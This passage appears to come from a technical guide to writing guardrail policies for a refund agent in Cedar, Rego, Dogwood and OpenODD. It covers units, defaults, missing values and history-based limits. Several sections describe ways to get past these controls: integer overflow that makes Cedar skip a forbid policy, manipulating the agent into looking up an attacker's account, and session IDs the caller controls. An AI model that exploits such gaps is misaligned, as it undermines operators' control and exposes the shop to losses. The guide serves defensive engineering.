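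Types, units and ranges don't catch every mistake, even when used together. The concept paper, for example, gives the attribute `too_cold` a limit of 20 °C in one syntax and −20 °C in the other. Both versions include the unit, one beside the number and the other in a separate `MEASURE` line, and both temperatures are plausible outdoors. Someone has to test both versions with the same temperature to find the mistake.

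### Cedar's types

Cedar's documentation lists ten types. The examples show what the refund agent could use them for.

| Type | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bool | True or false | Whether the order has had a refund |
| String | Text | The language of the message |
| Long | A whole number, up to about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ in either direction | An amount in cents |
| decimal | A number with at most four digits after the point | An amount in euros |
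| datetime | A moment, to the millisecond | When the parcel arrived |
| duration | A length of time, to the millisecond | How long ago it arrived |
| ipaddr | An internet address or a range of them | Where the login came from |
| Set | A collection of values | The languages the agent handles |
| Record | Named values, possibly nested | The arguments of the tool call |
| Entity | A principal, action or resource | The order |

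In Cedar, only the `duration` type has units. An author writes a duration as pairs of a number and a unit, as in `duration("2h30m")`, and Cedar's formal model measures it in milliseconds. Cedar has no type for length, mass, data volume or money. A schema can give `Long` a second name, such as `Cents`, but the validator treats both names as the same type.

The two number types can still help to keep euros and cents apart. According to Cedar's list of operators, the sign `<=` compares one `Long` with another, while decimals have a separate function, `lessThanOrEqual`. A shop could record every amount in euros as a `decimal` and every amount in cents as a `Long`. The validator would then reject `context.amount <= 200` for an amount in euros, because 200 is a `Long`. It would accept this version:

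```
context.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("200.0"))
```

The ".0" is necessary, since Cedar treats `decimal("200")` as an error.

The disadvantage is that Cedar does arithmetic only on `Long` values, which are whole numbers. A policy can add postage to a price stored in cents, but not to one stored as a decimal amount in euros. Cedar also has no division, though an author can often rewrite the condition using multiplication. For example, "at most half the price" becomes `context.amount * 2 <= resource.price`.

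If the result of a calculation is too large for a `Long`, the evaluation fails and Cedar ignores the policy, as it does when an attribute is missing. The validator doesn't detect this. Suppose the shop forbids a refund when `context.amount * 2 > resource.price`, and a separate policy permits refunds in general. An attacker who gets the agent to request a large enough amount can make the multiplication overflow, so that Cedar ignores the prohibition and allows the refund. The payment would surely fail, since the amount would have to exceed 46 quadrillion euros. If the policy author puts the calculation in the permission instead, an overflow makes Cedar ignore the permission and deny the request.

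### Rego's numbers and unit functions

Rego has JSON's value types (strings, numbers, Booleans, null, arrays and objects) plus sets. It supports more arithmetic than Cedar. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Reference* includes division and remainders, so a policy can convert cents to euros itself. Rego represents a time as a number of nanoseconds and has no types for currency or physical quantities.

Open Policy Agent does have two functions that read units. Its *Unit Built-ins* documentation describes `units.parse`, which turns text such as "10G" or "5K" into a number, and `units.parse_bytes`, which does the same for data sizes such as "10GB". An example policy in the documentation allows each container, an isolated package in which a server runs programs, at most "1Gi" of memory. This is converted to 1,073,741,824. The policy rejects a container called `batch` because its limit, "2Gi", converts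 to twice that number.

The functions handle inputs given in different scales of one unit, but they return a plain number that doesn't record whether it counts bytes or cents. The suffixes are also easy to misread. In `units.parse`, a capital M means a million and a small m means a thousandth, so "5M" and "5m" differ by a factor of a billion. Passing VeriODD's 12 metres to the function as "12m" would return 0.012. The same letter means minutes in Cedar's `duration("12m")` and metres in an OpenSCENARIO length. Anyone who copies limits from one of these languages to another should spell out the units in a comment.

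### Money, tokens, data, time and sensitivity

Apart from elapsed time, the quantities that limit an agent mostly lie outside SI, and each has its own trap.

An amount of money has a currency as well as a size. A limit of 20,000 "minor units" is €200 in euro cents but ¥20,000 in yen, which has no subdivision in everyday use. The shop's agent handles only euros, so one condition on the currency is enough. An agent that pays in several currencies needs either a limit for each or a dated exchange rate. A component outside the engine should do the conversion and record the rate it used, because otherwise nobody can later reconstruct why the engine allowed a payment.

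Operators can limit an agent's consumption in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Models divide text differently, so if the shop replaces its model, a limit of 50,000 tokens may cover more or less text than before, at a different price. The envelope should therefore name the model whose tokens it counts. A limit in euros is better for controlling cost.

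Units of data volume are easy to confuse because many programs label mebibytes (MiB, 1,048,576 bytes) as megabytes (MB, 1,000,000 bytes). OPA's `units.parse_bytes` distinguishes the two correctly if the input is labelled correctly. In Cedar, the author can only use a `Long`, which has no unit. An example in Cedar's documentation permits an action when `context.budget - context.downloaded > 100`, without giving a unit. The action is permitted until 100 MB of the budget is left if the numbers are in megabytes, but until only 100 bytes are left if they are in bytes.

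For elapsed time, Cedar's `duration` is the best type in either policy language. The shop can limit refunds to two weeks after delivery:

```
context.since_delivery <= duration("14d")
```

Fourteen days are 1,209,600,000 milliseconds. An author who copied that number into a Rego policy, where times are in nanoseconds, would give customers about 1.2 seconds to complain. The correct Cedar version may still differ from the shop's terms, because terms of sale usually count whole days. Cedar counts 14 periods of 24 hours, so a customer whose parcel came at ten in the morning loses the right to a refund at exactly that time 14 days later.

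Sensitivity levels, such as public, internal and confidential, have an order but no unit, so one document can be more sensitive than another but not twice as sensitive. Rego compares strings alphabetically, which puts these three levels in the order confidential, internal, public. A rule that lets the agent send documents up to "internal" would therefore allow confidential documents and block public ones. Cedar rejects `<` between strings, so the policy author has to list the permitted levels in a set or give each level a number.

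Numbers allow comparisons, but the author should leave gaps between them to make room for new values. OpenSCENARIO numbers the values in a list of fixed values 0, 1, 2 and so on, and by default gives a value added later the next number. If the shop numbered its levels this way and later added "partners only", a level between public and internal, the new level would be 3 and rank above confidential. If the original levels were 0, 10 and 20, the shop could give the new one 5.

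### Three ways to attach the unit

The simplest remedy is to put the unit in the attribute's name, as in `amount_cents`. This works in every language and needs no new software. A reviewer who sees `context.amount_cents <= 200` has a fair chance of noticing that €2 is an odd limit. Cedar's validator can't catch that mistake, because it doesn't interpret the unit in the name. But if the supplier switches to euros and renames the argument `amount_euros`, the shop can generate a new schema, and the validator will report every policy that still uses the old name. If the supplier keeps the old name after the switch, having the unit in the name is worse than leaving it out, because reviewers will trust the wrong unit.

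A second remedy is to fix one base unit for each quantity throughout the envelope, such as cents for money, bytes for data and milliseconds for time. Each connector to a tool converts its values before passing them to the engine, which can then compare any two amounts, including the refund and the purchase price in Brooker's rule. This remedy depends on people keeping to the agreed units. The concept paper's `speed < 60` went wrong under such an agreement, and a single connector that skips the conversion would bring back the €20,000 limit.

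The strongest remedy is a quantity type, whose values include their unit so that a program can convert them or reject the conversion. OpenSCENARIO has such types for physical quantities. For money, the better model is the vehicle data catalogue of COVESA, an industry alliance for connected vehicles. COVESA's *Data Units* assigns every unit to a quantity, such as length for metres and millimetres, and states that units of the same quantity should be convertible. A quantity can have any name and doesn't have to be physical, so one called "money in euros" could have the units euro and cent. But the published entries for metres and millimetres contain no conversion factor, so the program that uses the catalogue has to supply it.

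Neither Cedar nor Rego offers such a type, but an author can imitate part of it in Cedar with a record that holds a value and a unit:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  context.amount.unit == "EUR cent" &&
  context.amount.value <= 20000
};
```

If the tool reports 20,000 with the unit "EUR", this permission doesn't apply, and Cedar refuses the request unless another policy permits it. A policy that forbids refunds when the unit is "EUR cent" and the value exceeds 20,000 wouldn't block a large refund in euros. It should instead forbid refunds `unless` the unit is "EUR cent" and the value is at most 20,000. The record doesn't convert between units or reveal when a connector has labelled euros as cents.

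A single shop with one payment tool needs only the name `amount_cents`, cents as the base unit everywhere, and the two test refunds of €200 and €201. The record is worth the extra work once several tools report money in different ways, because a mismatch then causes a refusal that someone will investigate.

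## Writing the conditions and the default answer

Once the attributes have types and units, the author can combine them into rules. OpenODD, Cedar and Rego can all express the shop's three conditions for a refund, and they share a logical core. Some rules describe what to accept (inclusions) and others what to reject (exclusions). A document accepts a situation *s* if at least one inclusion holds and no exclusion does:

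accept(s) = (I₁(s) ∨ … ∨ Iₘ(s)) ∧ ¬(E₁(s) ∨ … ∨ Eₙ(s))

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The shop needs one inclusion and one exclusion:

I₁ = (language is English ∨ language is German) ∧ currency is euro

E₁ = the order has had a refund

Cedar's engine applies this formula automatically, policy authors must write it themselves in Rego, and OpenODD's permissive mode omits the first half. The formula also assumes that every condition is either true or false, which isn't the case when a value is missing.

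### Modules in OpenODD

In the OpenODD DSL editor, according to Cognisarc, each module contains sections that include or exclude, and the user chooses AND or OR as the operator for each section. The shop's rule could look like this in outline (the editor's own notation differs):

```
module "refund conditions", active
    include, joined by AND
        currency = euro
        module "languages", active
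            include, joined by OR
                language = English
                language = German
    exclude, joined by OR
        already refunded = yes
```

The first line names the module and switches it on. AND joins the conditions in the first include section, so all of them must hold. Only one of the languages has to match, so they are joined with OR in a nested module, which counts as one condition of the section around it. The exclude section also uses OR, so it rejects an order if any of its conditions holds. It has only one condition so far, but the OR will matter when the shop adds a second.

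Nesting also keeps related conditions together. ASAM's concept paper combines two ODDs, one for highways in sunshine at up to 130 km/h and one for urban roads in sunshine or rain at up to 50 km/h. In the combined ODD, each speed limit stays with its own type of road, and rain is allowed only on urban roads. Merging the two ODDs attribute by attribute would give "highway or urban, sunny or rainy, up to 130 km/h". That would allow driving through a town in the rain at 130 km/h, which neither original allows.

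Choosing the wrong operator can be just as serious. The concept paper also builds a weather ODD from three smaller ones: no storm, no more than light rain, and no snow. It joins them with AND, but a comment in the code suggests that a union would work too. If "union" has its usual meaning of OR, a storm without snow would be inside the ODD. The only weather outside it would be a storm with both snow and more than light rain.

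### No motorway in rain

One rule that the concept paper writes in both of its candidate syntaxes keeps a vehicle off motorways in rain. The first syntax follows OpenSCENARIO DSL:

```
keep(weather.rain != none => road != motorway)
```

`keep` introduces a constraint that every situation inside the ODD must satisfy. `!=` means "is not" and `=>` means "implies", so the line requires that if there is any rain, the road is not a motorway. Elsewhere the paper gives the rule as a motorway implying no rain. The two versions are equivalent because both exclude only a motorway in the rain.

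The second syntax treats an ODD like a database query that selects all suitable situations:

```
SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain
```

This is easier to read, but it leaves open whether a city road is inside the ODD. That depends on whether the ODD as a whole is restrictive, so that anything unmentioned is outside, or permissive, so that anything unmentioned is inside.

| Situation | `keep` line alone | `SUITABLE` line, restrictive | `SUITABLE` line, permissive |
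|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, dry | inside | inside | inside |
| Motorway, rain | outside | outside | outside |
| City road, dry | inside | outside | inside |
| City road, rain | inside | outside | inside |

A `keep` line can only remove situations, so it does not affect city roads. In the shared formula it is an exclusion, even though it looks like a requirement.

Version 1.0.0 kept the language behind the first syntax as one of its formats, but ASAM's list of formats doesn't include the query-like syntax. The editor still uses the main idea of that syntax, with include and exclude sections that serve the same purpose as `SUITABLE` and `UNSUITABLE`.

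### Permit and forbid in Cedar

In Cedar, the shop needs two policies:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.currency == "EUR" &&
  (context.language == "English" ||
   context.language == "German")
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { resource.refunded };
```

The first word gives the policy's effect. The parentheses after it hold the scope, which here covers any customer, the refund action and any order. The `when` clause adds conditions, with `&&` for "and" and `||` for "or". A semicolon ends the policy. In the second policy, `principal` and `resource` stand alone, so they match anyone and anything. `resource.refunded` is already true or false, so it needs no comparison.

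Cedar also has an `unless` clause. According to Cedar's documentation, a policy matches only if the request fits its scope, every `when` clause is true and every `unless` clause is false. Conditions within one policy therefore combine with "and", while separate `permit` policies are alternatives.

The engine then applies the shared formula. According to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, this formula allows a request only if a `permit` matches and no `forbid` applies. AWS has proved by automated reasoning that the order of the policies doesn't affect the result.

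None of this prevents an author from choosing the wrong comparison. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes an example refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the policy tests `context.input.amount < 500`, so Cedar refuses a refund of exactly $500. Shakeri's "up to 60 km/h" lost its boundary value in the same way.

### Named rules in Rego

For an English-speaking customer with an order in euros, the gateway might send this JSON document, which a Rego policy reads as `input`:

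```
{
  "language": "English",
  "order": { "currency": "EUR", "refunded": false }
}
```

The policy could be:

```
package refunds

default authz := false

authz if {
  allow
  not deny
}

allow if {
  input.order.currency == "EUR"
  input.language in {"English", "German"}
}

deny if input.order.refunded
```

`package` names the policy, so the gateway can ask for `refunds/authz`. The `default` line makes `authz` false when no `authz` rule succeeds. The next rule makes `authz` true if `allow` is true and `deny` is not. In Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, the lines inside braces combine with "and", and rules with the same name combine with "or". The `allow` rule therefore requires both the currency and language conditions to hold, and a second rule beginning with `deny if` would add another exclusion.

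In the example, both lines of `allow` are true. `deny` has no value because the order has had no refund, so `authz` is true.

The names `allow` and `deny` have no special meaning in Rego. Open Policy Agent's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends combining them in a rule like `authz`, whose two lines, `allow` and `not deny`, contain the whole shared formula. If someone deletes `not deny`, the prohibition on second refunds stays in the file but no longer affects the decision.

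Rego rules can also return values other than true and false, which allows a different kind of mistake. Suppose the shop defines `max_refund_cents` as 20,000 for regular customers and 5,000 for anyone who has just changed their address. If a regular customer has just changed their address, both rules apply, and Open Policy Agent returns an error because the limit can't have two values. The shop can rank the rules with `else`, or write each limit as a separate `deny` rule, in which case the lower limit applies automatically.

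### If there is heavy fog, drive at 40 km/h or less

Many limits apply only in certain circumstances. In the concept paper, a vehicle may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only at up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. Such an implication is false in just one case, when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false:

(fog ⇒ speed ≤ 40) = ¬(fog ∧ speed > 40)

At 70 km/h the vehicle is inside its ODD in clear weather but outside it in heavy fog. At 30 km/h it is inside its ODD in both conditions.

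The first candidate syntax writes the implication directly:

```
keep(weather.fog == heavy_fog => speed in [0..40]kph)
```

In an OpenODD module, the author can instead use an exclude section, joined by AND, with the conditions "fog = heavy" and "speed > 40 km/h". Cedar has no implication sign, but a `forbid` policy does the same:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"drive", resource)
when { context.fog == "heavy" && context.speed_kmh > 40 };
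```

So does a `deny` rule in Rego:

```
deny if {
  input.fog == "heavy"
  input.speed_kmh > 40
}
```

The second candidate syntax can also express the rule as an exclusion. The paper defines `speed_high` as 40 to 80 km/h and then writes `UNSUITABLE speed_high WHEN heavy_fog`. That line would have been enough, but the next one includes low speeds `EXCEPT WHEN heavy_fog`, which excludes the speeds the vehicle is supposed to use in fog. It also uses `speed_safe`, which the example never defines.

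A more tempting mistake is to write the fog rule as a second permission. Suppose one `permit` allows speeds up to 80 km/h and another allows speeds up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. At 70 km/h in heavy fog, the second policy doesn't match but the first does, so Cedar allows the request. Adding an inclusion can never make a document stricter, so the author has to put the restriction in an exclusion or in every inclusion it should limit.

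Inside a `permit`, the condition can be `context.fog != "heavy" || context.speed_kmh <= 40`. Cedar's `if … then … else` also works, but it needs parentheses. Take this condition for a car that may use only motorways:

```
if context.fog == "heavy" then context.speed_kmh <= 40
else true && context.road == "motorway"
```

Cedar reads the whole second line as the `else` part, so in heavy fog it never tests the road. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes the same mistake in a policy that accidentally gives owners access to restricted files. Putting parentheses around the expression from `if` to `true` makes the road test apply in any weather.

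### Defaults for whatever the author leaves out

An author can't list every condition, so each language needs a default answer for those left out. In ASAM's concept paper, a blank ODD contains nothing in restrictive mode and everything in its taxonomy in permissive mode. The paper recommends considering restrictive mode, especially for ODDs that are narrow or based on an existing taxonomy. It adds that the names can confuse people, because "the court allows act x" is permissive in law, but a list of allowed things in an ODD belongs to restrictive mode.

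The two modes differ most when the taxonomy changes. The concept paper's table has these consequences for an element that the ODD never mentions:

| The unmentioned element | Restrictive mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| is already in the taxonomy | outside | inside |
| is not in the taxonomy | outside | outside |
| joins the taxonomy later | outside | inside |

The last row is the dangerous case. In the paper's example, someone adds cloudbursts to a taxonomy that already has low, medium and heavy rainfall and thunderstorms. A permissive ODD written before the change now includes cloudbursts, although nobody has edited the ODD or tested the vehicle in a cloudburst. A reviewer who compares the ODD file from before and after the change will find no difference.

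The same would happen if the shop added an attachment attribute with the values "none" and "photo". A permissive ODD would immediately include photos. A restrictive ODD would exclude them, but it might also exclude messages without attachments, because it doesn't mention "none" either. The first candidate syntax solves this with `keep(all_default_values())`, which holds every attribute without a constraint at its default value. If the default is "none", the ODD still includes messages without attachments but excludes photos.

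Numbers need explicit limits in either mode. The concept paper points out that a permissive ODD with no statement about lane width accepts lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are too narrow for most cars.

Cedar has no such switch. With no policies, it denies every request, and a new tool stays unavailable until someone permits it. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, applies this default to every tool call and tells the agent why Cedar refused. An author can still create a permissive document by accident. A policy that begins `permit (principal, action, resource)` matches any action, including tools that the shop adds later.

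Negative conditions have a similar effect on a smaller scale. `resource.currency != "USD"` accepts pounds, yen and any currency the shop adds later, while `resource.currency == "EUR"` accepts only euros. This applies to all three languages. Restrictive mode doesn't prevent it, because the ODD has mentioned the attribute.

In Rego, the policy author chooses the default. Open Policy Agent's FAQ compares a policy that starts from `default allow := false` with one that starts from `default deny := false` and allows whatever it doesn't reject. If the author forgets a rule, the first policy blocks legitimate work and the second allows unwanted actions. The FAQ describes the second as useful for gradually tightening controls on a running system, but less suitable for security. For an agent that pays out money, blocking legitimate work is the better failure because customers will complain about a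 missing refund but rarely report one they shouldn't have received.

### When two rules disagree

Suppose one rule denies access to a company's finance pages and another lets each employee see their own page. Open Policy Agent's *Orderly versus Disorderly Policies* shows that whether employees can see their own pages depends on how the policy language resolves the conflict. If the first matching rule applies, swapping the two rules changes the decision. If order doesn't matter, someone has to choose whether denials override permissions or permissions override denials.

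In Cedar, `forbid` always overrides `permit`, so adding a `permit` can't create an exception to a prohibition. The exception has to go into the `forbid` policy as an `unless` clause. AWS stresses that this clause only keeps the prohibition from applying, so an exempted employee still needs a separate `permit`.

The query-like syntax in the concept paper is less clear about this. One example includes speeds above 10 km/h `EXCEPT WHEN rain.heavy`, and the next line includes heavy rain at speeds between 10 and 60 km/h. A car doing 30 km/h in heavy rain matches both the exception and the second line. If `EXCEPT WHEN` only limits its own line, as `unless` does in Cedar, the second line puts the car inside the ODD. If it overrides every other line, the car is outside and the second line has no effect. ASAM presumably meant the first, but the paper makes whoever writes the ODD responsible for keeping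 statements from changing each other's scope. Anyone who writes overlapping include and exclude sections in an OpenODD tool should test a situation that matches both.

### Missing values and errors

Suppose the shop moves its old orders to a new database and loses the `refunded` field. A customer who received a refund last year asks for another on the same order. Both policies above would allow the second refund.

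Cedar skips the `forbid` policy, as it does every policy that causes an error by referring to a missing attribute. The `permit` still matches, so the decision is allow. This is how Cedar's developers designed it. Cedar's source code contains a test with an empty context and four policies, added one at a time:

1. A `permit` for everything gives "allow".
2. A second `permit`, which tests the missing attribute `context.bad`, changes nothing.
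3. A `forbid` that tests the same missing attribute also changes nothing, so the answer is still "allow".
4. A `forbid` without conditions finally gives "deny".

According to a comment in the code, the developers discussed other ways to handle errors, but skipping is the only one available. Skipping prevents one faulty prohibition from locking every user out of a system. It is the wrong behavior for an agent's safety limits, however, because the agent could then take an action that the faulty prohibition was meant to block.

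One Cloud Please describes a Cedar policy that fails for the callers it is meant to block. The policy forbids connections to an administrator's endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` is true. The surrounding software sets this value for calls from the administrators' network but omits it for all others. Every call from outside that network therefore causes an error, Cedar skips the prohibition, and a general permission lets the call through.

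The remedy is to check that the value exists. For refunds, the shop can write:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { resource has refunded && resource.refunded == false };
```

The `has` operator tests whether the attribute exists. If it doesn't, Cedar skips the second test, the `unless` clause is false, and the prohibition applies. The shop now has to look up old orders by hand, but it avoids paying twice.

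Cedar's validator can catch part of this problem in advance because, according to Cedar's security guide, it reports an optional attribute used without a `has` check. However, its guarantee that a policy won't cause errors covers only data that fit the schema, and the shop's damaged orders don't. The gateway offers another safeguard. Cedar returns any errors along with its decision, and One Cloud Please suggests that software could turn an "allow" with errors into a refusal. But an error in an unrelated policy can then block a legitimate refund.

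Some errors stay hidden because Cedar doesn't evaluate conditions it doesn't need. In another example from One Cloud Please, a login policy accepts either the primary site or an emergency account, but misspells the attribute for the emergency account. While the primary site is running, the first condition is true, so Cedar doesn't evaluate the second, and the misspelling causes an error only in an emergency. A test suite for an agent should therefore test each alternative with the others false.

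Rego gets to the same payment without any error. As with the misspelled `curency`, a missing field leaves the whole condition undefined. Without `input.order.refunded`, the `deny` rule is undefined, `not deny` is true, and `authz` is true as long as `allow` is. Adding `default deny := false` doesn't help, because `not deny` is true for a false value too. The author has to require proof that there was no refund:

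```
deny if not input.order.refunded == false
```

If the field is missing, the comparison is undefined, `not` makes it true, and the rule denies the request. Assuming that the other conditions hold, the four versions give these decisions:

| Rule | No refund yet | Already refunded | Field missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar: `forbid` when refunded | allow | deny | allow |
| Cedar: `forbid` unless the field exists and is false | allow | deny | deny |
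| Rego: `deny` if refunded | allow | deny | allow |
| Rego: `deny` if not "refunded is false" | allow | deny | deny |

A missing value is safer in an inclusion than in an exclusion. If the language value is missing, Cedar skips the `permit`, Rego's `allow` is undefined, and both refuse the request. The shop could move the refund condition into the inclusion, but would then have to repeat the condition in every later `permit` or `allow` rule. An exclusion covers all of those rules, so it is usually the better place for the condition, provided it also handles the missing value.

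Rego's built-in functions can also produce undefined values. When a function fails, for example because it can't decode a malformed login token, Open Policy Agent by default treats the result as undefined and continues. An `allow` rule that needs the token then doesn't apply, as it should, but a `deny` rule that needs it no longer blocks the request. An option called "strict built-in errors" halts the evaluation instead. It covers only failing functions, so it wouldn't have prevented the shop's problem, which came from a missing field.

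Lists need similar care. If every item in an order must be returnable, a rule that looks for `some` returnable item is true as soon as one item qualifies. The correct keyword is `every`, but `every` is also true for an empty list, so an order whose items failed to load would pass.

The decision as a whole can be undefined too. In the commercial version of Open Policy Agent documented in Styra's *Preview API*, the server then reports success but leaves out the `result`. The line `default authz := false` prevents this for a correct query, but not if the gateway queries `refund/authz` when the package is called `refunds`. The gateway should run the tool only when it receives `true`, so that a missing `result` blocks the call.

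### A yes or no for every situation

ASAM's concept paper requires the language to place every situation, including uncertain ones, either inside or outside the ODD, which it calls a binary boundary. Software that has to start a fallback manoeuvre needs a definite answer. Cedar meets the same requirement in form, since it always returns allow or deny. Rego meets it only if the policy sets a default and returns only true or false.

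But a binary answer can still be wrong, as the second refund showed. The concept paper requires a decision in uncertain cases but doesn't specify which one. If a car's rain sensor fails, one program might treat "no rain detected" as dry and leave the car on the motorway, while another might treat it as possible rain and take the car off. SAE's definition favours the second, because nobody designed the car to drive on a motorway without knowing whether it is raining.

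For the refund agent, the component that detects the language has to make this decision before the policy engine sees the request. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that a short message is in German. The shop could set a threshold:

language = German if P(German) ≥ 0.9, otherwise "other"

The message then counts as "other", and the agent leaves it to a person. If the component crashes, it should also report "other" instead of omitting the value. The rule that accepts only English and German will correctly exclude "other", but a rule that excludes only Portuguese would let the message through.

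A yes-or-no answer also can't distinguish a refusal from a handover to a person. A Rego rule can return "refuse" or "hand over" instead. A Cedar policy can have an annotation, such as `@advice("hand over")`, that other software can read but that doesn't affect the decision. However, when Cedar refuses a request because no `permit` matched, no matching policy exists to provide the annotation. To hand a message in Portuguese to a person, the shop therefore needs an explicit `forbid` with that annotation for untested languages, even though the `permit` already excludes them.

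## Limiting sequences, totals and repeated actions

The rule against a second refund has worked so far because each order has a field, `refunded`, which another program sets after the payment. Many limits have no such field. The shop may want to require a manager's approval before any refund above €200, allow at most five refunds an hour, or limit one customer's refunds to €1,000 in total. These are temporal conditions, which refer to earlier events as well as the current request.

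### Why one request isn't enough

A Cedar engine computes its decision from the policies and the request, including the attributes that arrive with it:

decision = f(request)

If the agent sends exactly the same request twice, f returns the same answer twice. "At most one" needs "allow" followed by "deny", so no choice of f can express it. The decision has to depend on the history as well:

decision = f(request, history)

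Totals have the same problem. An example Cedar policy from AWS lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds below $500. Ten refunds of $499 would each satisfy the policy but total $4,990. With a lower limit, the agent could still pay out the same sum by making more requests.

An ODD shares this limit. It classifies situations by the values of their attributes, so two moments with the same values are either both inside or both outside. A car that has been driving for ten minutes can have the same COD as one that has been driving for ten hours. This causes fewer problems in driving, because past events often leave measurable effects, such as a road that is still wet after rain. An ODD can also include an attribute such as "hours since the last stop", but then the vehicle needs a component that keeps the count, and the ODD only tests the result.

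The same workaround is available in Rego if the caller supplies the history as data. Rego can count the items in any list it receives, as in `count(input.items) >= 5`, an example from Newton's *Rego Syntax Guide*. Suppose the gateway keeps a list of completed refunds and sends it with every request:

```
recent := [r |
  some r in input.history
  r.action == "refund"
  r.time_ns > time.now_ns() - 3600000000000
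]

deny if count(recent) >= 5

deny if {
  sum([r.amount_cents | some r in recent]) + input.amount_cents > 100000
}
```

`recent` collects the refunds from the past hour (3.6 trillion nanoseconds). The `count` rule blocks a sixth refund in that hour, and the `sum` rule blocks any refund that would take the hour's total above €1,000.

If the gateway leaves out `history`, Rego builds an empty list, counts zero refunds and denies nothing. Adding the rule `deny if not is_array(input.history)` makes the policy deny the request in that case. But no rule can detect that a list lacks some of its entries, so the limit depends on the code that stores the events, which the shop has to write itself.

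### Events and temporal conditions in Dogwood

Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, works like the Rego workaround, but the policy engine does the bookkeeping, so the shop doesn't have to maintain it. Ordinary conditions stay in `when`, and temporal ones go into a separate `when temporal` clause. According to InfoQ, the interpreter evaluates a temporal condition against the event history and puts the result into a field of the Cedar context, which Cedar then uses to make the decision.

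AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event for each action:

- `request`, for a call that the engine has authorized, with the call's arguments
- `response`, for a call that the tool has completed successfully, with the arguments and the results
- `error`, for a call that a policy denied or that failed in the tool

One of the guide's examples stops a bank's agent from sending money to an account number it has made up. With shortened names, the policy is:

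```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"transfer_funds",
  resource == Gateway::"my-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"get_account_balance"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
  }
};
```

Line by line:

- The lines from `permit` to the closing parenthesis are an ordinary Cedar scope. They cover any principal who requests a transfer through this gateway.
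- `when temporal` opens the condition on the history.
- `formerly within 1h` requires a matching event in the past hour. The rest of that line names the event, a balance lookup that succeeded.
- `eventResource: resource` restricts the search to events on the same gateway. AWS requires this line in every temporal condition.
- `output.accountId: context.input.toAccount` compares the account number that the lookup returned with the destination of the present transfer.

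If the agent looks up one account and then tries to pay another, no event matches and the engine denies the payment. The lookup needs its own `permit`, because the engine would otherwise deny it and record an `error`, which this condition ignores. The policy checks only that the agent looked the account up, so an attacker can get past it by persuading the agent to look up the attacker's own account first.

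Dogwood has four operators for the common cases. They are macros, shorthand for longer expressions in metric first-order temporal logic, which can express statements such as "at some time in the past hour there was a refund of x euros". Suppose a customer's session contains these refund requests, and the one at 11:05 is waiting for a decision:

| Time | Order | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A | €80 |
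| 10:20 | B | €50 |
| 10:40 | B | €30 |
| 11:05 | C | €40 |

A one-hour window starts at 10:05, so it excludes order A. It includes the current request, because AgentCore counts that request as part of the history when a condition refers to the same action.

| Operator | What it computes | Result at 11:05 |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether any event matches | true |
| `count_within` | How many events match | 3 |
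| `count_distinct_within` | How many different values they have, here order numbers | 2 |
| `sum_within` | The total of one field, here the amount | €120 |

AWS's guide writes totals in the longer form. Adapted to the shop, a cap of €1,000 looks like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (requested: Long).
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (pos: Timepoint).
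      where (formerly within 24h (Action::"refund"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.amount_cents: cents
      } && tp(pos)))) == requested
    && requested > 100000
};
```

The expression adds up the amount `cents` of every refund request in the past 24 hours and calls the total `requested`. The variable `pos` holds each event's position in the log, so that two refunds of €50 are counted separately. The last condition applies the prohibition when the total exceeds 100,000 cents. AWS's version uses `>=` with a threshold of 3,000, so it refuses a third transfer of 1,000, which would bring the total to exactly 3,000.

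### Seven permissions that cancel each other out

A cap belongs in a `forbid` policy, because in Cedar and Dogwood one matching `permit` is enough to allow an action unless a `forbid` also matches. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gets this wrong. It sets out seven controls for a hypothetical private banking agent, including that the agent must have checked the market price in the past 30 seconds, may trade at most $60,000 per session, and needs an advisor's approval for large trades. The post states that a trade goes through if all policies permit it, but all seven controls are `permit` policies, so any one of them can allow a trade. The approval policy permits any trade below $25,000, so a $20,000 trade passes even if the price is old and the session has already used up its $60,000.

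Two of the policies also test the wrong thing. The spending policy adds up a `cost` field from the price lookups instead of the trades. Another policy should stop the agent from trading once the advisor has been away for 15 minutes, but it has `unless` where it needs `when`, so it permits trades only while the advisor is away. Since one matching permit is enough to allow a trade, the agent can then make trades of any size.

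Dogwood is not at fault here, and the authoring guide correctly uses `forbid` for its spending cap and its rate limit. But the mistakes appeared in a tutorial by people who work on the product, and each policy looks reasonable on its own, so the shop should test its policies together, with sequences that ought to fail.

### The session sets the limits of the history

A Dogwood condition covers one session, a series of requests that share an ID. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller generates the ID and sends it in a header with each request, and a request without an ID fails if the engine contains a temporal policy. AgentCore combines the ID with the user's identity, so two users who send the same ID still have separate histories.

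Each new session starts with an empty history, so a limit of five refunds an hour applies to each session separately. AWS warns that such a limit won't stop a determined caller who controls the session ID. The shop's own software should issue the ID, perhaps one per customer per day, and the agent should have no way to change it. Even then, Dogwood can't cap the total refunds to all customers, because no session spans two users. AWS announced rate limiting in the gateway as a separate feature in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

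A window can reach back at most 24 hours. Brooker's rule of one refund per order has no time limit, so it still needs the `refunded` field in the order database to catch a customer who asks for a second refund two days later. The window is rolling, so "24h" means the last 24 hours, not "since midnight". Dogwood's roadmap includes windows with fixed boundaries.

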